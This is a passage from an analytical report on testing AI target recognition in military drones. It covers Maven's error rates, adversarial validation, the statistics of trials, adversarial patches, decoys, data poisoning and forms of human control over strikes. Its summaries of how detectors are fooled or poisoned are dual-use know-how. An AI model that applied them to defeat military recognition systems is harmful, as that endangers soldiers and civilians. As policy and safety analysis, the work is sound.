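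The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. Its figures do not establish that Maven caused any of the additional deaths, nor do they support the claim that it made strikes safer. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were first trained on thousands of hours of Somali footage.

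### Whether people would make fewer mistakes

People also misidentify targets. They get tired and frightened, and their skill may vary widely. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* argues that recognition software reduces these human limits and can cope with decoys and camouflage that deceive the eye. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification, and describes systems that look for civilians or protective symbols and pause an attack when they find them. A false positive in such a system leads to a missed opportunity to strike rather than a death.

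In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argues that AI would probably not have made the error behind the strike on the Minab school, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. He cites former military officials who blame the people who compiled the target lists. Analysts had missed both the new wall in the images and public information about the school.

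The Vals AI results weaken the part of that argument about images, since several models marked the school even with up-to-date pictures that showed the wall. The results do not test the part about searching, because the models were asked to mark targets in pictures, not to look up what the building was. People and AI may both be to blame. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI all played a role, according to International Business Times UK. Palantir, which makes the targeting platform Maven Smart System, said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

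Direct comparisons between people and software are scarce. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Pentagon data from 2024 showed that human analysts identified objects with 84% accuracy, while Maven managed about 60%, or below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognition software may have improved in the two years since. "Accuracy" also counts missed targets and wrong ones together, so an analyst who misses targets could score the same as one who marks the wrong objects. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system was about 25% accurate in real conditions but reported 90% confidence in its answers. The general who described it blamed the training data.

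Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. That contradicts the CSIS view, at least for his company's drones. His operators always give the final command to strike.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) replies to the case for machines by describing his own mistake. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

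Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and telling these apart requires judging intent and context. He thinks more data and computing power will not make software able to do this. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target.

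That concession fits the arithmetic, since a high base rate makes even a mediocre detector precise. His example of the child shows well what a class label leaves out. But his story also counts against relying on people. If the same radio messages led both the snipers and the machine-gunners to expect an enemy, their judgments were not independent, so human errors can be correlated too. He also gives no figures on how often soldiers judge intent correctly, which he needs to show that they do it better than software.

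A fair test would give the same recordings to people alone, to software alone and to people reviewing the software's marks. Reviewers need their own group because automation bias could lead them to leave most of the software's errors in place. Everyone would have as much time as on a real mission. The recordings would contain civilians, wounded soldiers and ambulances in realistic proportions, and the testers would have independently confirmed what each one was. They would then compare false-positive rates at the same recall, because marking fewer objects can lower the false-positive rate while missing more real targets.

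Detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5% would take roughly 4,700 different civilian objects for each group. Software might well make fewer errors than people over open water but more in a village. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for assessing systems under the conditions in which armies actually use them. Self-driving cars are a precedent. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that Waymo's robotaxis still work only in carefully mapped areas, even though the company collected data over millions of miles and tested the cars under human supervision.

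Armies could also use their own records to compare civilian harm in strikes with and without recognition software. Outsiders cannot do this for Maven, and the AI Now Institute points out that the public has no access to evaluations of Lavender and Gospel, two AI targeting systems used in Gaza.

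## Testing a model against new conditions and deliberate deception

A false-positive rate measured over summer fields may not hold over snow. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which an army uses it. The cause can be weather, a new camera, an unfamiliar region or cages that the enemy has welded onto its tanks.

The term "adversarial validation" is used for two different kinds of test. One is a statistical comparison of training data with new data, and it involves no enemy. The other is a trial against an opponent who tries to deceive the system. A model can easily pass one and fail the other, so the claim that it "passed adversarial validation" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies which test was run.

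### Recognisers that failed somewhere new

An early public example comes from an experimental US Air Force targeting program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, 13 December 2021). The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile, viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles, which a different sensor viewed from almost directly overhead. On the second task, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence.

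People usually attribute this failure to the new viewing angle. They are probably right, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and Simpson's account does not separate the effects of the three changes. Collecting images from more angles is the obvious remedy, but an air force can't photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from wherever it likes. Developers therefore increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, which may differ from real ones in other ways.

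Snow similarly reduced Maven's success rate in recognising tanks, from its usual level of about 60% to 30%, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by York (2024) in *NYT*. Soldiers had a rate of 84%, but there is no matching figure for snow, so the gap between people and software in winter could be larger or smaller than these numbers suggest.

Snow was one of several new conditions in which Maven's models performed poorly. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that models which had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks, including those with their turrets blown off. The Maven team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Detection scores, which had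 dropped to between 10% and 30%, began to recover. Manson said this took time but did not say how far the scores rose.

### Comparing new footage with old

The statistical form of adversarial validation can give some warning before a model fails. Suppose a developer trained a detector on footage from summer and autumn, and the first snow has just fallen. The developer then does the following:

1. Mix a sample of the training frames with a sample of the new ones, and label each frame only "old" or "new".
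2. Train a separate classifier on part of this mixture to tell old frames from new.
3. Have the classifier score the remaining frames, with a higher score meaning "more likely new".
4. Pair every old frame with every new one, and count how often the new frame has the higher score.

The result is the share in step 4, which statisticians call the area under the curve, or AUC. A classifier that guesses scores about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means it found no difference between the two sets, while a score near 1 means it can tell them apart almost every time. With snow on the ground, the score would probably be close to 1.

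The test doesn't require anyone to draw boxes around tanks, because each frame's label is the set it came from. A unit can therefore run it on the day new footage arrives, long before annotators could prepare an accuracy test. The highest-scoring frames are also sensible to annotate first, since they resemble the old data least.

The detector may still work well when the score is high. If the new camera prints the time in a corner of the picture, the classifier can score 1 using only that corner, while the detector finds tanks as well as before. The developer has to check what separates the two sets, or measure recall and precision on some annotated new frames.

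A low score is more dangerous to rely on. Suppose that 1% of the new frames show something the training data never contained, such as a column of ambulances, and the other 99% look just like the old ones. Even a perfect classifier can rank only that 1% reliably, and for the rest it is guessing, so the score is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

Nobody would notice that in practice. The test also compares only how the pictures look. If civilians start driving a type of pickup that only soldiers used before, the frames may look the same as last month's, and the score would stay near 0.5 even though the right label has changed. The test covers only conditions that somebody has already filmed.

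The test can also mislead if frames from one flight are in both the part the classifier learns from and the part it is tested on. The classifier can then memorise a particular field or road and use it to recognise the flight, so it may score near 1 even when the old and new flights are of the same general kind. The developer can check the procedure by running it on two random halves of the training flights. If each flight's frames are kept in only one part, the result should be about 0.5.

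### Holding out flights, places and seasons

The same mistake does more harm when developers test the detector itself. The Avengers collection has between 50 and 500 labelled frames per flight. If a developer puts a random 80% of the frames into the training set and the rest into the test set, almost every flight ends up in both. A test frame of a tank beside a ruined barn then has dozens of near-copies in the training set, some recorded a fraction of a second earlier. The detector can do well by recognising the barn, so the test doesn't measure how it will perform on its next mission, where there is no such barn.

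Assigning each flight entirely to the training set or the test set keeps near-identical frames from appearing in both, but the same barn can still appear in both because other flights cross the same village. The developer should therefore also hold out whole places, seasons and units. Maven's results in snow show why seasons matter. Units differ in their cameras, flying heights and habits, and some share far more footage than others. Testing on footage recorded after all the training footage is closest to actual use, because the model is always used against a later enemy than the one in its training footage.

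A developer who doesn't want to permanently exclude a region from training can train on nine of ten regions, test on the other, and repeat until each has been the test region once. The developer should keep each region's results separate. A model that finds 99% of targets in nine regions and 9% in the tenth averages 90%, but that average is useless to a commander in the tenth region.

*Federated Learning for Object Detection* gives some idea of how much a narrow set of examples weakens a detector. For artillery, detectors trained on one simulated drone's images had an average precision of 0.44, compared with 0.77 for those trained on all four drones' images. Each drone had fewer images as well as a different mix of targets, so the drop has at least two causes. Sherpa.ai's researchers also divided the images according to the most common target in each one, rather than by flight or place, so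 images of the same field could go to several drones. Testing the detectors in a region that no drone had filmed would probably have lowered the scores further.

Companies in Avengers Labs cannot make these splits alone, because they do not see the frames and the ministry removes details that would identify a place or unit. The ministry could attach an arbitrary code to each flight, place and unit. Companies could then hold out all frames with a given code without learning where they were filmed.

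### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a model makes no error in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the model makes no errors in 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. One error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

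The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Frames from one flight share the light, the ground and often the very same vehicle, so if the model is right about one frame it will probably be right about the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation between results within a flight. For 3,000 frames from 30 flights, *m* is 100. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as 3,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 59 trials, and a test without errors gives a bound of about 5% instead of 0.1%.

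| Flights | Frames per flight | Effective trials | 95% bound if there are no errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 59 | 5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 | 39% |

Every row has 3,000 frames. Adding frames to the same flights hardly helps, because at this correlation 30 flights can never be equivalent to more than 60 independent trials. For a bound of 0.1% with 100 frames per flight, the developer needs about 1,500 flights. That is a lot for one company to fly, but Ukraine's defence ministry has already annotated footage from tens of thousands of flights and could reserve 1,500 of them for testing.

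The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 30 flights would count as 275 trials and give a bound of about 1.1%. A test without errors cannot show how errors cluster, so the developer has to estimate the correlation from older models that made mistakes. Flights over the same village also resemble each other, which further lowers the effective number of trials.

These bounds apply only to the kinds of places and weather in the test. Three thousand error-free trials in July put no bound on the error rate in January. A developer who wants a separate 1% bound for each of four seasons in five regions needs 300 independent trials for each of the 20 combinations, or 6,000 in all. By the earlier calculation, a drone over a town would have to be tested on 38,500 civilian objects to show 90% precision. Those objects must also be independent, so repeated photographs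 of one car park would not count as separate trials.

### What Ukraine tested in September 2026

By these standards, Ukraine's trial of drone guidance in September 2026 was very small. Each of seven companies had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle twice. The drone had to lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six products passed, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recommended them for procurement. The ministry called the trial the first large-scale test of such guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. This was progress, because a common scenario lets buyers compare products without relying on sellers' figures.

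The trial supports only modest conclusions about hit rates. If a company hit the vehicle twice in a row and stopped, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its hit rate is above 22%.

A larger gap is that the published scenario has only one vehicle, so it doesn't test whether a drone would follow the wrong one. The seven companies made at most 21 attempts between them. Even if a civilian van had crossed the road in every attempt and no drone had followed it, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 13%, and that is for seven different products combined. The ministry also didn't mention jamming, darkness, smoke, camouflage or decoys, though it may have tested some of these without publishing the results.

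It did not report where the misses landed either. According to Hindustan Times, the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had most likely picked out propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It missed them, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The recognition software may have worked as intended, and a test of recognition alone would have counted the flight as a success.

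A more demanding trial could keep the same course and add a civilian vehicle of similar size that passes close to the target, or a line of trees that hides the target for a few seconds. Testers would then count how often a drone that had lost its target locked on to the wrong vehicle. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 5% of the time, each product would have to complete 59 independent runs without such an error. With unarmed drones that break off before impact, these runs would mostly require time.

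### When an opponent chooses the conditions

A random test sample, however large, cannot show how a model will perform against someone trying to deceive it. Suppose one in 1,000 possible appearances of a tank defeats a detector. A test with 300 randomly chosen tanks has a 74% chance of including no tank with such an appearance. The flaw would matter little in ordinary use, but an enemy who discovers it can give every tank that appearance. Testing against an opponent, the second kind of adversarial validation, therefore needs people who look for failures.

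Different forms of deception cause different errors. A decoy is an object built to resemble a target, and each one the software marks is a false positive. If there are as many convincing decoys as real howitzers, and the software marks both equally often, precision cannot exceed 50%. A decoy wastes a weapon, and if it stands near houses, it also draws an attack towards them. Camouflage produces false negatives. Altered surfaces are a special case of camouflage, in which a computer-designed pattern disturbs a detector even though a person would still see a vehicle in the picture.

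Misses caused by camouflage can also harm civilians. If the software stops finding tanks, a unit may lower the threshold to detect them again. In the earlier example of a town, lowering the threshold multiplied the wrong marks by five.

In data poisoning, someone corrupts images or labels before the model is trained so that it learns the wrong thing. A saboteur could deliberately introduce consistent errors about one kind of object, like the mislabelled farm vehicles, that careless annotators would produce only by accident. The poisoned model can still score normally on every test that does not contain the affected object.

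The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which advised the US Air Force, recommends adding attacks on the AI component, including its integrity, to ordinary cybersecurity tests. A company in Avengers Labs can attack its own finished model but cannot inspect the labels for tampering, so the ministry has to do that. A buyer of Enabled Intelligence's footage is not much better placed, because the company has not disclosed where the footage came from. Tampering is even harder to find when drones learn from one another by exchanging weights, because nobody sees the images behind another drone's update.

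### Effects in simulation and outdoors

Most published attacks on detectors were carried out entirely on computers. RAND, an American research institute, says that many of its own experiments altered digital images and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. It calls this the best case for the attacker and warns that each success rate applies only to the model tested.

An enemy in this war might plausibly gain full knowledge of a model. Drones crash every day, and an army that recovers a working model can study it at leisure. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code that specified what the drones would attack. To deceive a model, though, an enemy has to change the vehicle, because he cannot edit the digital image inside a drone's camera. The change must remain visible from a distance, in changing light and at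 an angle he doesn't control.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns against a detector of cars seen from above. In simulation, the best arrangement cut the detector's score for the presence of an object by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a different arrangement did best, reducing the score to between about a fifth and a third of its normal value. That is still a large effect, but a defender who had prepared only for the arrangement that did best in simulation would have prepared for the wrong one. Adding artificial weather to the simulation did not reliably make the patterns more effective. The detector was YOLOv3, an old design, and the attackers had full knowledge of it.

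*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used a stricter test. It compared each designed marking with a control of the same size, because sticking anything on a vehicle hides part of it. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from the presence of an object, whatever its design. The design itself added at most 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors, but up to about 12 points on some models that classify an image pixel by pixel.

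Their test with real printed markings detected no effect, but this offers little reassurance. The upper bound was 13.3% and the simulated value was 12.1%, so the test could not rule out that the markings worked as well outdoors as in simulation. If this was a 95% bound after no successes, it corresponds to about 21 independent trials, and 24 would have been enough to exclude 12.1%.

The earlier outdoor work that Shrestha and colleagues review had mixed results. Du and colleagues reported that their attack on an overhead detector transferred to real cars. Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks much harder to carry out physically than earlier research implied, and den Hollander and colleagues found that the effect weakened with distance.

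At the other extreme, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in a physical test. The researchers used a projector in near darkness to maximize contrast, and had only a few samples. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's score fell below a threshold, and in one group of samples the scores were known only to be under 0.55. A detector with a lower threshold might still have found some of those vehicles. The result shows that a pattern designed on a computer can also work in front of a real camera, but it is poor evidence of how well such a pattern would work on a muddy tank in daylight.

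These studies suggest that specially designed patterns can fool individual detectors, but that an enemy could not rely on them. Ordinary camouflage, such as netting and branches, may well be a bigger problem. It requires no knowledge of the model, and Matviyuk of Aero Center already blames camouflage for the many targets that automatic targeting misses.

### Defences and their costs

Every common defence takes something away from the drone, the unit or the developer.

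| Defence | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Train on altered images as well as ordinary ones | More computing and often some accuracy on ordinary images |
| Combine daylight and thermal cameras | Weight, power and price, plus the work of lining up two pictures |
| Look again from another angle or distance | Time, battery charge and exposure to enemy fire |
| Compare two differently built models | Up to twice the computing on a small drone |
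| Set aside images unlike the training data | More missed targets and more work for operators |
| Record the origin of each image and label | Staff time, and slower delivery of new footage |

Training on altered images helps mainly against the kinds of alteration that the developer thought of. Checking the target from a second angle depends less on predicting the enemy's method, since a pattern that works from overhead may not work from the side. A second angle does not help against a good full-size decoy, which looks like a howitzer from every side. A thermal camera may reveal that the decoy has no warm engine, but the enemy can add a heater, and a real howitzer that has stood idle all night is also cold.

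A filter that sets aside unfamiliar images is in effect running the statistical form of adversarial validation on board, one frame at a time. If it wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary images, it would lose about 35 of the 700 targets that the software found near the trenches in the earlier example. In the first snow it might reject nearly everything. This is the right outcome for a drone that selects its own targets, because nobody knows how well the drone recognises anything in snow. But a unit under fire in winter may disagree and switch the filter off.

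### Why each retraining reopens the question

Retraining adjusts all of a model's weights, including those it used to recognise objects it already handled well. A model that has improved in snow can become worse at telling tractors from artillery, so test results from the old version do not carry over to the new one. A developer who held out one region's data for testing will also want to train on it before release, and the released model will then differ slightly from the one that passed the test.

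According to CEPA, the innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion, Americans supporting Ukraine phoned Microsoft and Amazon and had Maven's models retrained overnight.

Frequent updates also give a weak model more chances to pass by luck. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without an error. If a developer tests 14 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one has a clean run is about 50%. Reusing the same test data causes a different problem, because the developer gradually picks changes that suit those particular pictures. An honest developer would therefore report how many versions failed before one passed.

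Those who want faster deployment reply that slow testing also leads to deaths. During the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a member of the Maven team who believes the civilians would be alive if the military had not had to delay putting AI on its drone feeds. A Google engineer who had opposed her company's part in Maven was unconvinced: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

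The Kabul example is weak evidence against testing. The team member blamed the delay on resistance at Google, not on a test programme, and nobody has shown that the software of the time would have recognised the people in danger. Early Maven models were wrong in more than half of their detections. Skipping tests saved no time in Somalia. Kraus also recounts that the team met its deadline to field AI by the end of 2017, but special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it.

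The general argument is stronger than that example. Suppose that 100 enemy guns a week come into view in snow, and that the old model finds 30% of them while a retrained model finds 70%. During a two-week test, 80 guns that the new model would have found go undetected, and some of them will kill people. But if retraining has also raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, and the drones see 10,000 civilian objects a week, the new model adds 200 wrong marks every week until someone notices. Releasing the model early may be right if an operator properly examines each mark, but it is very hard to defend if the drones attack what they mark.

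An army can also avoid much of the delay. A small detector needs about a hundredth of a second per image, so it could check pictures of 38,500 civilian objects in less than seven minutes. Finding that many different objects and confirming what each one was takes much longer. An army can do this work continuously, keep the recordings away from its developers, and run every new version against them overnight. It would have to add recent flights and remove old ones, or the test would go out of date along with the training data. Flight trials like the one in September would still take longer, but they could concentrate on what recordings can't show, such as where a drone goes after it loses its target.

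Policy groups disagree about how much of this testing should come before a purchase. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, calls for certification before the government awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and weakness to deception are design problems that operators cannot correct later. CEPA would rather develop the rules while armies field the technology. Ukraine's September trial came before procurement, as ARI would want, but it tested only whether the drones could hit the vehicle. Software updates will change the drones after the army buys them, and the ministry has not said whether the six companies must repeat the test for each update.

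## What a human can control during a mission

No test covers every village and season, so governments also promise that a person will stay in control of the weapon. That can mean someone looks at each target before a drone attacks it, or only that someone switched the drone on.

### From a campaign phrase to a definition

In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can authorise an attack. The ministry said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It considered this legal as long as the system properly assessed the requirements of the law. Meanwhile, ministers were telling Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

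Article 36's *Killer Robots*, which the British campaign group published in April 2013, pointed out this mismatch and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. The group set out three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners know what is in the target area, why the system suggested an object and what effects the weapon will have there.
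- Action: a person has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 also argued that setting a mission's parameters is not enough, because anyone launching even a fully autonomous weapon would set some. Two months later, a minister assured Parliament that a person always sets the parameters of the few defensive systems that can work automatically, as Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records. The government was therefore offering as reassurance the same safeguard that Article 36 had called insufficient. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) then presented the phrase "meaningful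 human control" to delegates at the UN weapons talks.

Many governments could support the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because nobody had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from theories of when people are responsible for their own actions. They set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

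Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack artillery along the road from the earlier example. She wants to destroy guns, but not if children are standing next to one. To check tracking, one asks whether the drone would still attack if children were beside the gun, or if the object were a farm vehicle with a long boom. A drone that recognises only artillery and flies without supervision would attack despite the children, so it fails the check even on a day when the road is empty and it hits a real howitzer. An operator who watches the video and can stop the attack could correct this failure, because the "system" includes the people who run it.

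Suppose the developer knows that the software confuses farm vehicles with guns but assumes the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but believes the software can tell the two apart. Tracing requires one person to both understand the software and accept responsibility for the attack. Neither person does both, so the drone is not under meaningful human control, even though nobody intended to misuse it.

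A person can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. She is guilty because she is in control. A person who meets both conditions can also make an honest mistake. After his platoon shot and wounded two fellow Rangers in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. It is hard to imagine a clearer case of tracing.

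People can also disagree about whose reasons count under this definition, since designers and legislators qualify as well as operators, and about how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. Two governments could therefore adopt the definition and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

### Judgment, involvement and control

Some governments use other wording. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment when deciding to launch, so this wording does not require anyone to approve each target.

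British ministers promised human "control" in 2013. The government's 2022 policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners welcomed the recognition of a limit but criticised the lack of detail. The 2026 competition for swarm software again promises "appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", because someone who presses the start button is involved even if they cannot control what the swarm does next.

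Outlook India reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable and weapons designed to target people, and would place strict restrictions on the rest.

The table applies each position to a person who sets an area and a class of target, presses start and then watches nothing.

| Position | Would this be enough? |
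| --- | --- |
| Article 36: meaningful human control over individual attacks | No |
| United States: appropriate levels of human judgment | Possibly, if judgment at launch counts as appropriate |
| United Kingdom: appropriate human involvement | Possibly, since the government has not defined "appropriate" |
| Red Cross: prohibitions and strict restrictions | Not if the class is people; for artillery, it depends on the restrictions |

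Whether a person chose a drone's target can depend on what counts as the target. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* gives two accounts of the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia. In one, the drone chose its final target; in the other, it locked on after a human operator had picked the target. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, where the software selected an object, most likely propane tanks. A person therefore chose the target if it was the station, but the software chose it if it was the tanks. An army that calls a whole site the target could promise that people choose every target, even if nobody sees what its drones attack.

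### Limits set before launch

People can first exercise control before take-off, by limiting where the drone may attack, for how long and which class of object. A Swedish test that the technology press reported in September 2026 relied on such limits. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that people set the mission and pressed start, and the drone then picked its own target with the help of a human-drawn map. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems and the drone from BAE Systems Bofors. After searching for about 200 seconds, the drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds, according to *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Tom's Hardware).

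Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter demonstration in Sweden in which people could likewise set target priorities beforehand, but no operator took part in the pursuit. If a higher-priority target came into view during the flight, the software could switch to it without human approval. People could therefore decide in advance what kind of object the drone would attack, but not which one. The company also says users can choose a lower level of autonomy to suit their rules of engagement.

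In the test that Amir describes, a standby pilot had a continuous link to the drone and could have taken over. The drone did not need the link to complete its mission, which Scaleout presents as an advantage under jamming. But jamming could also stop the pilot from taking over, so the pilot would be least useful in the conditions for which the company designed the system. The published accounts do not mention any civilian vehicles on the range, and the organisers presumably knew what was there, whereas a commander on a real front would have to find out.

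Whoever limits the area of a mission needs to know what it contains besides the targets. Suppose the software wrongly marks 1% of non-targets as targets, and its errors are independent. With five non-targets in the area, the chance that it marks at least one is about 5%. With 50, the chance is about 40%. A smaller area reduces the risk without any improvement to the software.

A time limit matters because her information goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter the area at random, at an average of two an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is about 16% during a 320-second mission and 86% over a full hour. If she limits the mission to a class of target, she must know what the software confuses with that class.

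These limits fail if she was wrong about the area from the start, or if the drone miscalculates its position and leaves the area without detecting that it has. They can also fail because a commander has too much to consider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, the likely presence of civilians, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that an official procedure alone would enable commanders to judge all of this.

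### Approving each target

When a person approves each target, the drone proposes an object and waits. The operator has to know what the object is, who or what is around it, and whether it is still a lawful target. Approval can fail because the video is poor, the link drops, or there is too little time.

The time available is simple to calculate:

seconds per decision = seconds between one drone's proposals ÷ number of drones

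If each drone proposes one target every five minutes, the result is:

| Drones per operator | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 3 |

With 40 drones, an operator has 7.5 seconds to find the object in the picture, identify it, look for people nearby and decide whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. She would have to do this 480 times an hour without looking away.

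The real situation would be worse, because proposals do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each review takes the same time *s*, a standard result from the theory of queues gives the average wait before the operator even looks at a proposal:

average wait = *s* × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of her time spent reviewing. If each review takes six seconds, *u* is 6/7.5, or 80%, and the average wait is 12 seconds. If each review takes seven seconds, the average wait is 49 seconds, in which a lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 680 metres. If reviews take longer than 7.5 seconds, the backlog keeps growing. An operator who falls behind has a strong incentive to look less carefully.

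An army can add operators, but checking targets from 40 drones at 30 seconds each would keep four people constantly busy, so it would need at least five or six. That gives up much of the staff saving that makes armies want swarms. The army can also raise the software's threshold and accept more missed targets, or have operators approve several objects together. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several objects, so a single approval could reasonably cover four guns in one field. Approving every gun along ten kilometres of road, however, would in effect only limit the area and class of target.

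Pressure to use fewer people per decision is already strong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite an American corps that used Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, with only 20 people and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. They also think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets from Lavender, the system used in Gaza, are probably wrong. They attribute the outcomes to the levels of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If that is right, the more important human decision was setting the threshold, long before anyone looked at an individual target.

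According to Outlook India, Israel says that analysts identify a target, an authorised officer approves it and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A single operator with 40 drones would have to do all three jobs.

### Veto and abort

With a veto, the drone announces its target and attacks unless someone objects within a set time. The operator needs to know everything she would need to approve an attack, and must also notice that the countdown has started. The main difference is that the drone attacks if she does nothing, whereas it would not attack without her approval under an approval system.

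Suppose 40 drones each propose one target in the first five minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each target. She can check only 20 in that time. If the drones need her approval to attack, the other 20 wait, but if she has only a veto, they attack objects that nobody has checked. At the 89% precision calculated earlier for an area near the trenches, about two of those 20 objects would be wrong targets. In the town, where precision was 7%, 18 or 19 would be wrong.

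A lost link has the same effect. A drone that needs approval has no permission to attack, while a drone that attacks unless someone objects will attack because no objection can reach it. Developers can program the second kind to treat silence as a refusal when the link is lost, but then it cannot attack under jamming either, which was the supposed advantage of a veto.

An abort calls off an attack that is already under way. For it to work, the operator has to learn of a change, such as a family coming out of the house beside the target, and the command has to reach the drone in time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds and the last 50 in less than two. An abort can therefore help if someone sees the change early, but it is unlikely to save a person who steps out at the last moment. The drone also needs somewhere safe to go, because it may still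 kill someone if it breaks off over a village and crashes there.

The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike carried no radio antenna, so none of these later controls was available and any human control came before launch.

### One person and a hundred robots

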